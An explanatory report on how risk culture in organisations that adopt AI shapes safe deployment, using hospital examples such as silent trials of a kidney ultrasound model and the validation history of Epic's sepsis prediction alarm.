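# How risk culture in organisations that adopt AI affects safe deployment

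## Risk culture and the points where an adopter can catch a model's flaws

Risk culture is an organisation's shared habits of noticing, discussing, accepting and acting on risk. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because most organisations that use AI did not build it. A hospital that buys software to read chest X-rays, for example, is an adopter. It relies on claims from the vendor that supplies the software, and may never see the system's design or training data. The hospital can still look for flaws by testing the software on its own patients, running it for a while without acting on the results, and monitoring it in use. It can also switch the software off. Whether it does any of this depends on money, law and contracts, and on how staff and managers habitually respond to doubts.

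### Culture, appetite and written controls

Bank supervisors gave the term "risk culture" much of its present meaning. In its *Guidance on Supervisory Interaction with Financial Institutions on Risk Culture* (2014), the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, called weak risk culture a root cause of the global financial crisis. It described risk culture as an institution's norms, attitudes and behaviours around risk awareness, risk taking and risk management. The Board asked supervisors to look at how a bank's directors assess its existing culture, but set no target culture. A 2009 definition by the Institute of International Finance, an association of banks, is closer to daily work. The trade article *Risk culture survey* quotes it as concerning how people "identify, understand, discuss, and act on" risks.

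Risk appetite is narrower than risk culture. It is the amount and kind of failure an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. Large internet companies express theirs as an "error budget", an amount of failure agreed in advance. A service with a budget of 0.1% downtime may be unavailable for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and once those minutes are used up, engineers can hold back new features. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, an analysis of what AI practice could learn from industrial disasters, argue that the budget works because leaders have committed beforehand to a reputation for reliability. Leaders can usually override the budget, but doing so is deliberately burdensome and leads to a formal review.

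The error budget is a written control, like a policy, an approval form or a contract clause, but the willingness to delay a launch when the budget has run out is part of an organisation's culture. Two hospitals can file the same risk assessment, even if one did so after an argument that changed the plan and the other did so the afternoon before the deadline. Kroll and colleagues use the accounting scholar Michael Power's phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" for the second kind of documentation.

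They also warn against treating culture as a thing to install. Engineers, they write, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, often think of it as an operating system that one could load onto an organisation. But culture only makes certain acts permissible, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one. Whether the overruling holds depends on the organisation having decided beforehand to take a small loss to avoid a large one. It follows that nobody can read a culture off a policy document, and the better evidence is what people did when a warning reached them. (Particular safety practices may be easier to copy than a whole culture, a question that researchers have put to trial with hospital checklists.)

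### Counting a model's errors

Most tests of a model use a few measures. Suppose the X-ray software analyses 1,000 invented scans, 50 of which show a tumour.

| | Tumour | No tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the scan | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Software does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the software flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of healthy scans that it leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 90%). The other 95 healthy scans are flagged, and these are false positives. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct (40 of 135, or about 30%). A radiologist who uses this software will therefore find that about seven in ten flags are wrong, which someone who read "90% specificity" in a brochure might not expect.

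Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. At a second hospital, where only 10 scans in 1,000 show a tumour, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct flags and 99 false ones, so the positive predictive value would fall to about 7%. The product could therefore be useless there even if the vendor's figures were accurate.

Software of this kind usually gives each scan a score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more tumours but also raises more false alarms, so whoever sets it is expressing a risk appetite, knowingly or not. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with a tumour scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1.0 is perfect. Staff can't tell from a good AUC alone how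 many false alarms they will face at the threshold in use.

### One system's path through a hospital

The X-ray software can go wrong before anyone has chosen it. If patients wait because the hospital has too few follow-up appointments, faster flagging only shifts the wait to a later stage. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) summarises a buyer's guide from NHSX, then the digital unit of England's health service. The guide advised officials to ask what problem they were solving and whether simpler automation would do. A model can also predict the wrong thing, which is harder to notice. Kroll and colleagues cite a widely used American model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients and used past healthcare costs to measure sickness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs.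 Its developers had worried about bias and still missed this. Such flaws get through when organisations habitually start from an available product or available data and look for a use. *AI as an intervention* recommends starting from the patient outcome that the hospital wants and reasoning backward.

At purchase, the adopter can discover that the vendor's evidence is thin or comes from patients unlike its own. Regulatory clearance does not guarantee that the evidence is adequate. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US regulator.

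An English programme gave £21 million to 12 networks, covering 66 hospital trusts, for AI in chest diagnostics. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) studied the programme for *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, interviewing staff and suppliers, observing meetings and reading the tender documents. Each network received four to nine bids. Some members of the buying panels doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and several said the volume of supporting material, some of it excessively technical, made an informed choice harder. Every panel had to score equity, but interviewees said the score did not generally change the selection, and some called it "box-ticking". The panels followed the rules but lacked the time and knowledge to make the required scoring effective. Some networks coped by having members score only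 the criteria they understood, and Ramsay and colleagues also suggest demonstrating the tools on the hospital's own imaging systems.

Local validation means testing the model on the adopter's own data before relying on it. The X-ray department would run the software on past scans whose outcomes it knows and fill in its own version of the table above. That can reveal a different mix of patients, a scanner missing from the training data, or a condition too rare for the flags to be useful. Adopters skip local validation out of deference to the vendor that tested the model or a famous hospital that uses it. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have issued guidance against this. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that the guidance recommends asking vendors how they validated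 a tool, how they evaluated bias and whether they can validate it locally.

Old records, though, are often cleaner than live data. A silent trial tests a model on live cases while hiding its output from the people making decisions. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which had an obstruction that would need surgery. On held-back data from its original set, it reached an AUC of 0.90, with 92% sensitivity and 69% specificity. In the silent trial, a separate team ran it on new patients from August to December 2020, and the AUC was 0.50. Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 0% because the model flagged all 523 kidneys, 387 of them wrongly.

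The main cause was a change in image format. The training images were JPEGs, and the new ones arrived as PNGs. The team had first suspected the patients, who were younger than before and had more obstructions on the right side, but adding age and side to the model barely helped. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUC rose to 0.85, and after retraining it reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Specificity was still only 54%, because the clinicians had chosen to aim for 90% sensitivity, given that a missed obstruction does more harm than a false alarm. Kwong and colleagues had built the model themselves, so they could examine how it worked. A hospital that had bought the model could have detected the collapse just as well but would probably have needed the vendor to explain it.

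A silent period can also pass without anyone checking whether the model was right. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer reported checking outputs against what clinicians found on site. No formal guidelines exist for such trials. Adopters may be tempted to treat the period as an IT test and go live once the software connects and results appear.

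An adopter cannot know how staff will use a model's output until it runs a pilot, a limited live use meant to inform a decision to expand, change or stop. Radiologists may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or the model's flags may slow them down. The English programme told readers to finish their own assessment before opening the AI result. This is a sensible rule, but its effect depends on whether readers still follow it at the end of a long shift. A pilot fails as a test when managers have already promised to expand use of the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* therefore recommends setting a rollback plan before a high-risk tool goes live.

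When an AI system moves from pilot to full use, people who were never part of the pilot begin to use it. At one English site, a hazard assessment showed that the imaging system did not control access for each person, so untrained staff could open the AI results. The site started a training log, but its staff recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department with a large and changing workforce. The dangerous habit at this stage is assuming that a human in the loop will catch whatever the earlier checks missed.

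A model's performance can also decline after deployment. New software versions, altered data feeds, new devices, a changing population and redesigned work can each invalidate earlier tests, and *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* treats any of them as a reason to reassess. A routine upgrade could cause the Toronto file-format problem at any time. Monitoring lapses most easily when the hospital and vendor each assume the other is doing it. For this reason, the Joint Commission guidance calls for naming the responsible parties and agreeing on monitoring duties during procurement, according to the law firm Katten's summary, *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. There is little evidence on which kinds of monitoring work. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, found limited mature evidence from systems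 in routine care, so most of this advice rests on expert judgement.

When a radiologist spots a tumour that the software missed and corrects the scan report, she protects one patient. Her department learns from this near miss, an error that could have caused harm but did not, only if she reports it. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises the American advice that hospitals feed AI incidents into the safety reporting system staff already use, and send confidential, de-identified reports to independent bodies so that other hospitals hear of them. Staff soon stop reporting incidents if they see no result.

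The decision to withdraw a model is an adopter's last chance to catch its flaws, and the one with the fewest rules. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025) records a research roundtable on whether to deploy or retire models, whose participants began by observing that few standard protocols exist for managing these systems over their lifetimes. By the time withdrawal is considered, the contract has years to run, a manager's reputation is tied to the project, and staff may have lost the routine that the software replaced. The *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* advises agencies to specify in advance which results would trigger retraining or suspension. The NHSX guide included how to remove a system among the questions to ask before buying it.

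### High reliability and normal accidents

Much of the thinking about such habits comes from research on a few dangerous workplaces. In the 1980s Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley, studied American nuclear aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They wanted to know how high-reliability organisations (HROs) run hazardous, complex operations with far fewer serious accidents than expected. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew five principles from this work and popularised them in their book *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

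Preoccupation with failure means treating small anomalies as information about the whole system, so the X-ray department investigates one bizarre flag even though nobody came to harm. Reluctance to simplify means not stopping at the first convenient explanation. Three missed tumours might look like careless reading until someone notices that all three scans came from the same portable machine. Sensitivity to operations means that managers know how the work is going today, for instance because one of them sat in the reading room and saw staff closing the alert window unread. Commitment to resilience means expecting errors and practising recovering from them, as a department does when it works one day a month without the software. Deference to expertise means that whoever knows most makes the decision, whatever their rank, so a night-shift radiographer can stop the system without waiting for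 a director.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had been more pessimistic in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that even a well-managed system will eventually have a serious accident if its parts interact in ways nobody foresees (interactive complexity) and one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling). He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system. Extra safeguards may even make things worse, because they add more parts that can interact, people assume someone else is checking, and managers run the operation faster. If such a system could cause catastrophic harm, Perrow would redesign or abandon it.

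The two schools agree that complexity and tight coupling can produce a disaster, and both look for causes in organisations before they look at individual operators. They disagree about how far organisation can prevent such disasters. HRO researchers can point to workplaces that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not, which is the test Roberts proposed for the HRO label. Critics reply that the researchers picked organisations with good records and then looked for what they did well, so without a comparison group nobody can tell which habits prevented accidents. Perrow's thesis is hard to test because he called accidents inevitable without setting a time limit, so his defenders can say of any plant with fifty safe years that its accident is still to come.

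For an adopter, the dispute is about whether adding one more control helps. Kroll and colleagues follow the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that it can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model, but that redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better still. This is a reasonable middle position, though a hospital that buys a product can model only part of what it runs. The hospital can still choose how tightly to couple the software to its work. For example, a radiologist who sees the software's flag after doing her own reading has time to catch a mistake, which she would not have if the flag cancelled appointments automatically. There is also reason to be cautious about applying ideas from high-reliability organisations (HROs) to AI, because a flight-deck crew learns within seconds that a landing went wrong,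 while a radiology department may not learn of a missed tumour until a year later, if ever.

### How warnings lose their force

Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 when rubber seals failed in the cold, explains how a careful organisation can come to accept a danger. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem less worrying, until it counted as a known and tolerable problem. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. Several engineers still objected to launching in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor overrode their objections. The hypothetical X-ray software would create the same conditions every day. Seven in ten of its flags would be false, so a radiologist who dismissed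 one would usually be right, and each correct dismissal would make the next one quicker.

People also withhold warnings when they expect punishment. In 1997 the psychologist James Reason proposed a "just culture", in which discipline depends on a person's conduct rather than on the harm that followed. Under this approach, a radiologist who reads a scan carefully, accepts a wrong AI result and then reports the error should get support, while one who signs off scans unread should be held accountable even if no patient is harmed. AI makes it harder to decide who deserves discipline, because the person closest to the error may have had no way to see the flaw.

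Kroll and colleagues gather these ideas into six "unlearned lessons". They write mainly for AI developers, but each lesson has an obvious counterpart for adopters.

- Poor risk perception: organisations underestimate danger because knowledge of it lies scattered, as it did before the Challenger launch.
- Incentives: business pressure led Boeing to argue that a control system's record in a military tanker was evidence enough for the 737 MAX, where it worked differently. A hospital that relies on another hospital's results reasons in the same way.
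- Permanent rush: the US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* to get it back to sea, and later lost it.
- No bad news: when an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds, the bank changed the model's assumptions. It collapsed about two and a half years later.
- Safe components do not imply safe systems: at Chernobyl the disaster grew out of interactions among parts that had not individually failed. In Toronto, too, the image files and the model each worked as built.
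- Kick the can: designers and managers push responsibility down to the user, so that a nurse takes the blame for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice.

The list is limited as evidence because it draws on disasters. Many organisations rush and hide bad news without a disaster following, and they do not appear in accident reports. The lessons are more useful for deciding where to look in an investigation than for predicting who will fail. Kroll and colleagues are also wary of the usual remedy, an appointed critic. A critic without independence, information or influence provides only the appearance of scrutiny. Bank regulators have tried to solve this problem by demanding "effective challenge" from people with the standing to force changes.

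### Why organisations adopt AI and why they abandon it

Safety research mostly takes the technology as given, while diffusion research studies why organisations acquire it. The field takes its basic vocabulary from Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). Rogers held that an innovation spreads faster when people see it as better than what they have, when it fits how they already work, and when it is simple, easy to try and visibly successful elsewhere. He also observed that preventive innovations spread slowly, because their benefit is that something does not happen. Checks on AI software are preventive in this sense. An organisation can see within a week that the software saves time on reports, but it cannot see a disaster that a silent trial averted.

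Organisations also copy each other. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty tend to imitate others they regard as successful. A peer's choice is useful evidence if the peer tested the product. But if each hospital relied on the one before it, a hundred hospitals could adopt a product that only one of them had tested, or none had. In the English chest programme, the ten networks studied chose only two of the sixteen suppliers that bid. Those two may have been the best, but the networks had also shared specification documents and sample questions, which may have led them to similar choices. The evaluation does not separate the two explanations.

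An organisation can buy a technology and hardly use it. An audit in Norway, cited in *Beyond Adoption* (Greenhalgh, Wherton and colleagues, 2017), found that three-quarters of hospitals had adopted remote consultation in principle, yet in 2013 it accounted for fewer than 1% of outpatient consultations in the specialties taking part. To explain this and many similar disappointments, Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier frameworks and followed six British technology programmes for up to three years. They developed the NASSS framework, named for non-adoption, abandonment, and the challenges of scale-up, spread and sustainability. Its users examine seven domains: the illness, the technology, its value and to whom, the staff and patients who must use it, the organisation, the wider policy and regulatory context, and how all of these change one another over time. They rate each domain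 as simple, complicated (many interacting parts) or complex (unpredictable, and impossible to break into separate parts). Complicated programmes were hard but possible to carry through, while those that were complex in several domains rarely, if ever, became routine.

In one case, staff judged eleven people with cognitive impairment suitable for satellite tracking devices. Seven agreed to use one, and three were still doing so at the end of the 18-month study. Video consultations became established for some diabetes and cancer patients, but a busy antenatal diabetes clinic gave them up because its patients saw several specialists in one visit and carried their own paper notes. In both examples the technology could work, but it did not fit well with the circumstances in which it was used. Ramsay and colleagues, who used NASSS to analyse the chest programme, found a similar problem with AI.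 Sites were to start using the software in December 2023, but by June 2025 it was live in 43 of the 66 trusts.

The framework came out of a small set of programmes in one country, and Greenhalgh and colleagues present it as subject to further testing. It also addresses whether a technology will last, which is separate from whether it is safe. A model with a hidden flaw will spread easily if it is simple to install, popular with staff and cheap. *C-reactive protein diagnostic test uptake in primary care* points out that, under the framework, a refusal to adopt can count as a success when the concerns behind it are reasonable. A hospital that drops the X-ray software after a bad silent trial would therefore count as a success, even if the project's sponsors record it as a failure.

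## US hospitals and the Epic sepsis alarm

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's abnormal response to an infection. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a summary by the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). Treatment works best early, but early sepsis resembles many other illnesses, and doctors are often sure of it only afterwards. An alarm that detected it a few hours sooner could save lives. Hundreds of hospitals switched on an alarm designed to do this, made by Epic, the company that supplied their patient-record software, before independent researchers had tested it adequately.

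### How the alarm spread

Epic Systems sells electronic record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems. Its original sepsis model is a weighted formula that turns a patient's age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and procedures into a score from 0 to 100. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculates the score throughout a patient's stay and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

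Epic did not charge for the model. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* summarises an investigation by the news site STAT of Epic's "honor roll", a programme begun in 2017. Hospitals could receive up to $1 million if they started using Epic's predictive algorithms and made other technical upgrades. Epic said the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could meet its sepsis requirement with another vendor's model or their own. But a hospital that already kept its records in Epic could meet the requirement by turning on Epic's model, while a rival product would have needed a new contract and a new data connection.

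MedCity News (2021) notes that hospitals often use algorithms like Epic's sepsis model with little regulatory review. Employees of several major health systems told STAT that the model routinely failed to spot sepsis in advance and often raised false alarms. Some hospitals reported benefits for patients after refining it, but this took at least a year.

At least one adopter, the Colorado health system UCHealth, tested the model early. It licensed the model in 2017 and compared it with its existing early-warning score on 8,206 stays at five hospitals. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, found that Epic's model did better, with an AUC of 0.73 against 0.62. (One of the nine authors worked for Epic.) But the score typically reached the alert threshold seven hours after staff had first drawn blood for a lactate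 test, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that staff might have noticed some patients before the model flagged them, and suggested that part of the delay was because the model did not run in emergency departments. They had measured what later proved to be the model's most serious weakness, but they had designed the study to test whether the model was better than the old score.

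### The Michigan count

A test at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, made the model notorious. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had stated.

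With alerts set at a score of six or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity was therefore 33% (843 of 2,552) and positive predictive value was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

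Many of the 843 correct alerts would have added little. Only 183 of these patients had not received timely antibiotics, which the researchers defined as before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. That is one in every 38 patients flagged. Alerts might still have led to slightly earlier treatment for some of the other 660, so more than 183 patients could have benefited, but 183 is a better guide than 843 to how often the model could have identified sepsis that staff had not already acted on.

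The model flagged an average of about 22 hospitalisations a day over the 319-day study, of which two or three involved sepsis. If each assessment took ten minutes (an assumption for illustration), the false alerts alone would have used about a thousand hours of staff time. The greater harm may be that staff learn to discount the alerts. Like the radiologist whose X-ray flags are mostly false, a nurse who finds seven patients without sepsis for every one with it may answer the next alert more slowly or close it unread. Clinicians call this alert fatigue. It is a reasonable response to a poor tool, but it is dangerous for the patients who do have sepsis.

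The Michigan study inferred alert fatigue from the number of alerts and how few were useful. Research on other sepsis alerts looks more directly at clinical work. At a children's intensive care unit in Michigan, *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* found more than twice as many automated alerts as was desirable, often for patients whose sepsis the bedside staff had already identified. Routine breathing treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. An alert also kept returning unless the nurse completed a screening form exactly as designed, so busy staff got more alerts. In *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, many trainee doctors described existing sepsis alerts as disruptive and unhelpful.

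The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, more than a year before the validation appeared, because nurses reported too many. It had admitted its first Covid-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the complaint against records from four health systems. Between the third week before each system's first Covid-19 case and the third week after it, daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of inpatients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study did not measure accuracy. But the nurses were right about the burden, and someone with the authority to switch off the alerts listened to them. This is what HRO researchers mean by sensitivity to operations,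 and it led to action before the statistical evidence was published.

### Epic's reply and the start of sepsis

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan findings. The company argued that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that should come before live use. It said they had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. It answered the charge of secrecy by saying that customers could see the full formula and its inputs.

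The point about tuning is partly persuasive, since a hospital that adjusts a model to its own patients may get better results. The point about the threshold is weaker. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan's hospital operations committee chose an alert threshold of six, within Epic's recommended range of five to eight. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. It also could not have raised the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Access to the formula mainly helps a hospital that employs someone able to test it.

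Epic and the Michigan researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, which no single test can settle. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss sepsis, though he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. A model trained this way learns to predict the cases that doctors recognise, at the time they recognise them. The Michigan team instead combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnostic codes backed by physical signs of sepsis, and counted only scores from before the onset.

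Kamran and colleagues showed that the model's score depends heavily on which predictions are counted. They scored the same model three times on data from 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations, each time discarding more of its later predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
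| Only those before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first result looks excellent, and the last is slightly worse than chance. The model's inputs included medicines, so an order for antibiotics could raise the score after a doctor had already concluded that the patient had sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. In 85% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment came before the patient formally met the criteria, so the problem affected most of these cases. UCHealth's seven-hour delay after the lactate test now looks like an early sign of label leakage.

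The last row perhaps slightly underrates the model. It counts blood tests as signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, but an alert that comes after a test and before antibiotics could still speed up treatment. When Kamran and colleagues counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs, the AUC was 0.55, which is better but still poor. A hospital deciding whether to buy a model would do well to ask the vendor which predictions its accuracy figure counts as successes and when they were made.

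Epic also said its alarm had prevented deaths, and its examples included a 22% fall in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health, a health system in South Carolina. Fewer deaths would matter more than any AUC, but the evidence is weak. The published Prisma study, which Dutta, McMurry and colleagues discuss in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), compared patients before and after the alert was introduced and found 44% lower odds of dying in hospital from sepsis. But it identified sepsis patients from billing codes, and a hospital that is looking harder for sepsis will record milder cases, so its death rate can fall even if care hasn't improved.

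### Why one model gives different results

Results varied between hospitals, and not all matched Michigan's. Patrick Lyons and colleagues examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A likely reason is that very sick patients already have abnormal heart rates and blood results, so sepsis stands out less. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals whose patients are less seriously ill.

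*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) later pooled three studies of the original model, including this one, and found an average AUC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index was 99.7%, meaning that almost none of the variation between results looked like chance. Because the differences between sites are real, the average is of very little use to an individual hospital, which can't learn how well the model works there from results elsewhere.

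### The revised model

Epic began developing a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that the company adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that combines suspected infection with signs of failing organs. The new model is an ensemble of decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients' records. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency an Epic Deception*, saw this retraining as a retreat from the promise of a model that worked as soon as a hospital installed it.

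Hospitals were slow to move to the second version of Epic's model. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, according to Epic's figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. More than 100 organisations still used the first version, four years after the Michigan study and three years after the second version became available.

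Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it on their own past patients before going live. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
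| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new model beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old model reached AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. Comparing the new 0.82 directly with Michigan's 0.63 from 2021 would be misleading, because the newer study includes emergency patients who went home and defines sepsis differently. The new model also remained fairly accurate when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised the illness. Such early prediction had been a major weakness of the old model.

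The sites still differ. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many cases that a threshold of 14 catches. MetroHealth had the best AUC but not the best positive predictive value, because so few of its patients had sepsis. The model also needs a blood count to work reliably in the first hour of care, so the researchers had to leave out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the accuracy figures don't include them.

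Each hospital let the new model trigger alerts from the first day, ran the old one silently in the background and left the clinical routine unchanged. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both models silently, but the hospitals depended on them for care. Live use makes the test less reliable because an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so a patient can meet the definition partly because of the alert. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

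All four systems, including Michigan, had used the old model for their alerts until then. Michigan's own researchers had exposed the model's flaws in 2021, but its first data on the new version date from November 2024. Dependence may explain some of the delay. Once an alarm is part of a hospital's routine for a deadly illness, turning it off feels like removing a protection, even if there is evidence that the protection is slight. Withdrawing a tool is a different kind of decision from pausing it for a few weeks in an emergency.

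Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, took more care before starting. It trained the second version on about 250,000 of its own encounters and ran it silently at nine hospitals from March to August 2024 before considering clinical use. Dutta and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 over 198,494 encounters. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median of 3.4 hours' warning. It also flagged a fifth of all encounters, and only 11% of those flags were correct.

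A headline AUC can overstate a model's performance. More than two-thirds of the patients visited the emergency department and went home, and they are comparatively easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who are harder to classify and more important. The number of cases also depended on the definition of sepsis. Over the same six months, there were 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the federal surveillance definition and 2,366 under the criteria based on Medicare's quality measure. A hospital that adopts the model to improve its Medicare scores would need to check it against the Medicare-based criteria, since Epic trained it on another definition.

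Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, silently tested the version that had not been retrained locally. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) first used the common method of taking each patient's highest score. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. They then judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse would see them, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

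A popular remedy for alert fatigue is to mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend muting and found that it substantially reduced the number of alerts, though it could not make them more accurate. At Tufts, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53, because patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, and muting then hides the later, correct alert. A hospital considering muting therefore needs to test on its own patients how many correct alerts it would lose in exchange for fewer interruptions.

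None of these studies shows whether the revised model saves lives, which depends partly on who receives the alert. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study of a different Epic product, the Deterioration Index. Fewer inpatients died after its alerts began calling the rapid response team automatically. This association can't prove that the alerts caused the drop in deaths, but it is a reason to test the response to alerts along with the model. A specialist team whose job is to assess doubtful cases may tolerate more false alarms than a ward nurse who has other patients to look after.

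### How many hospitals check

Hospitals that publish validation studies have researchers on staff. For other hospitals, the main evidence is an American Hospital Association survey, which usually goes to the chief information officer. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2023 responses from 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*.

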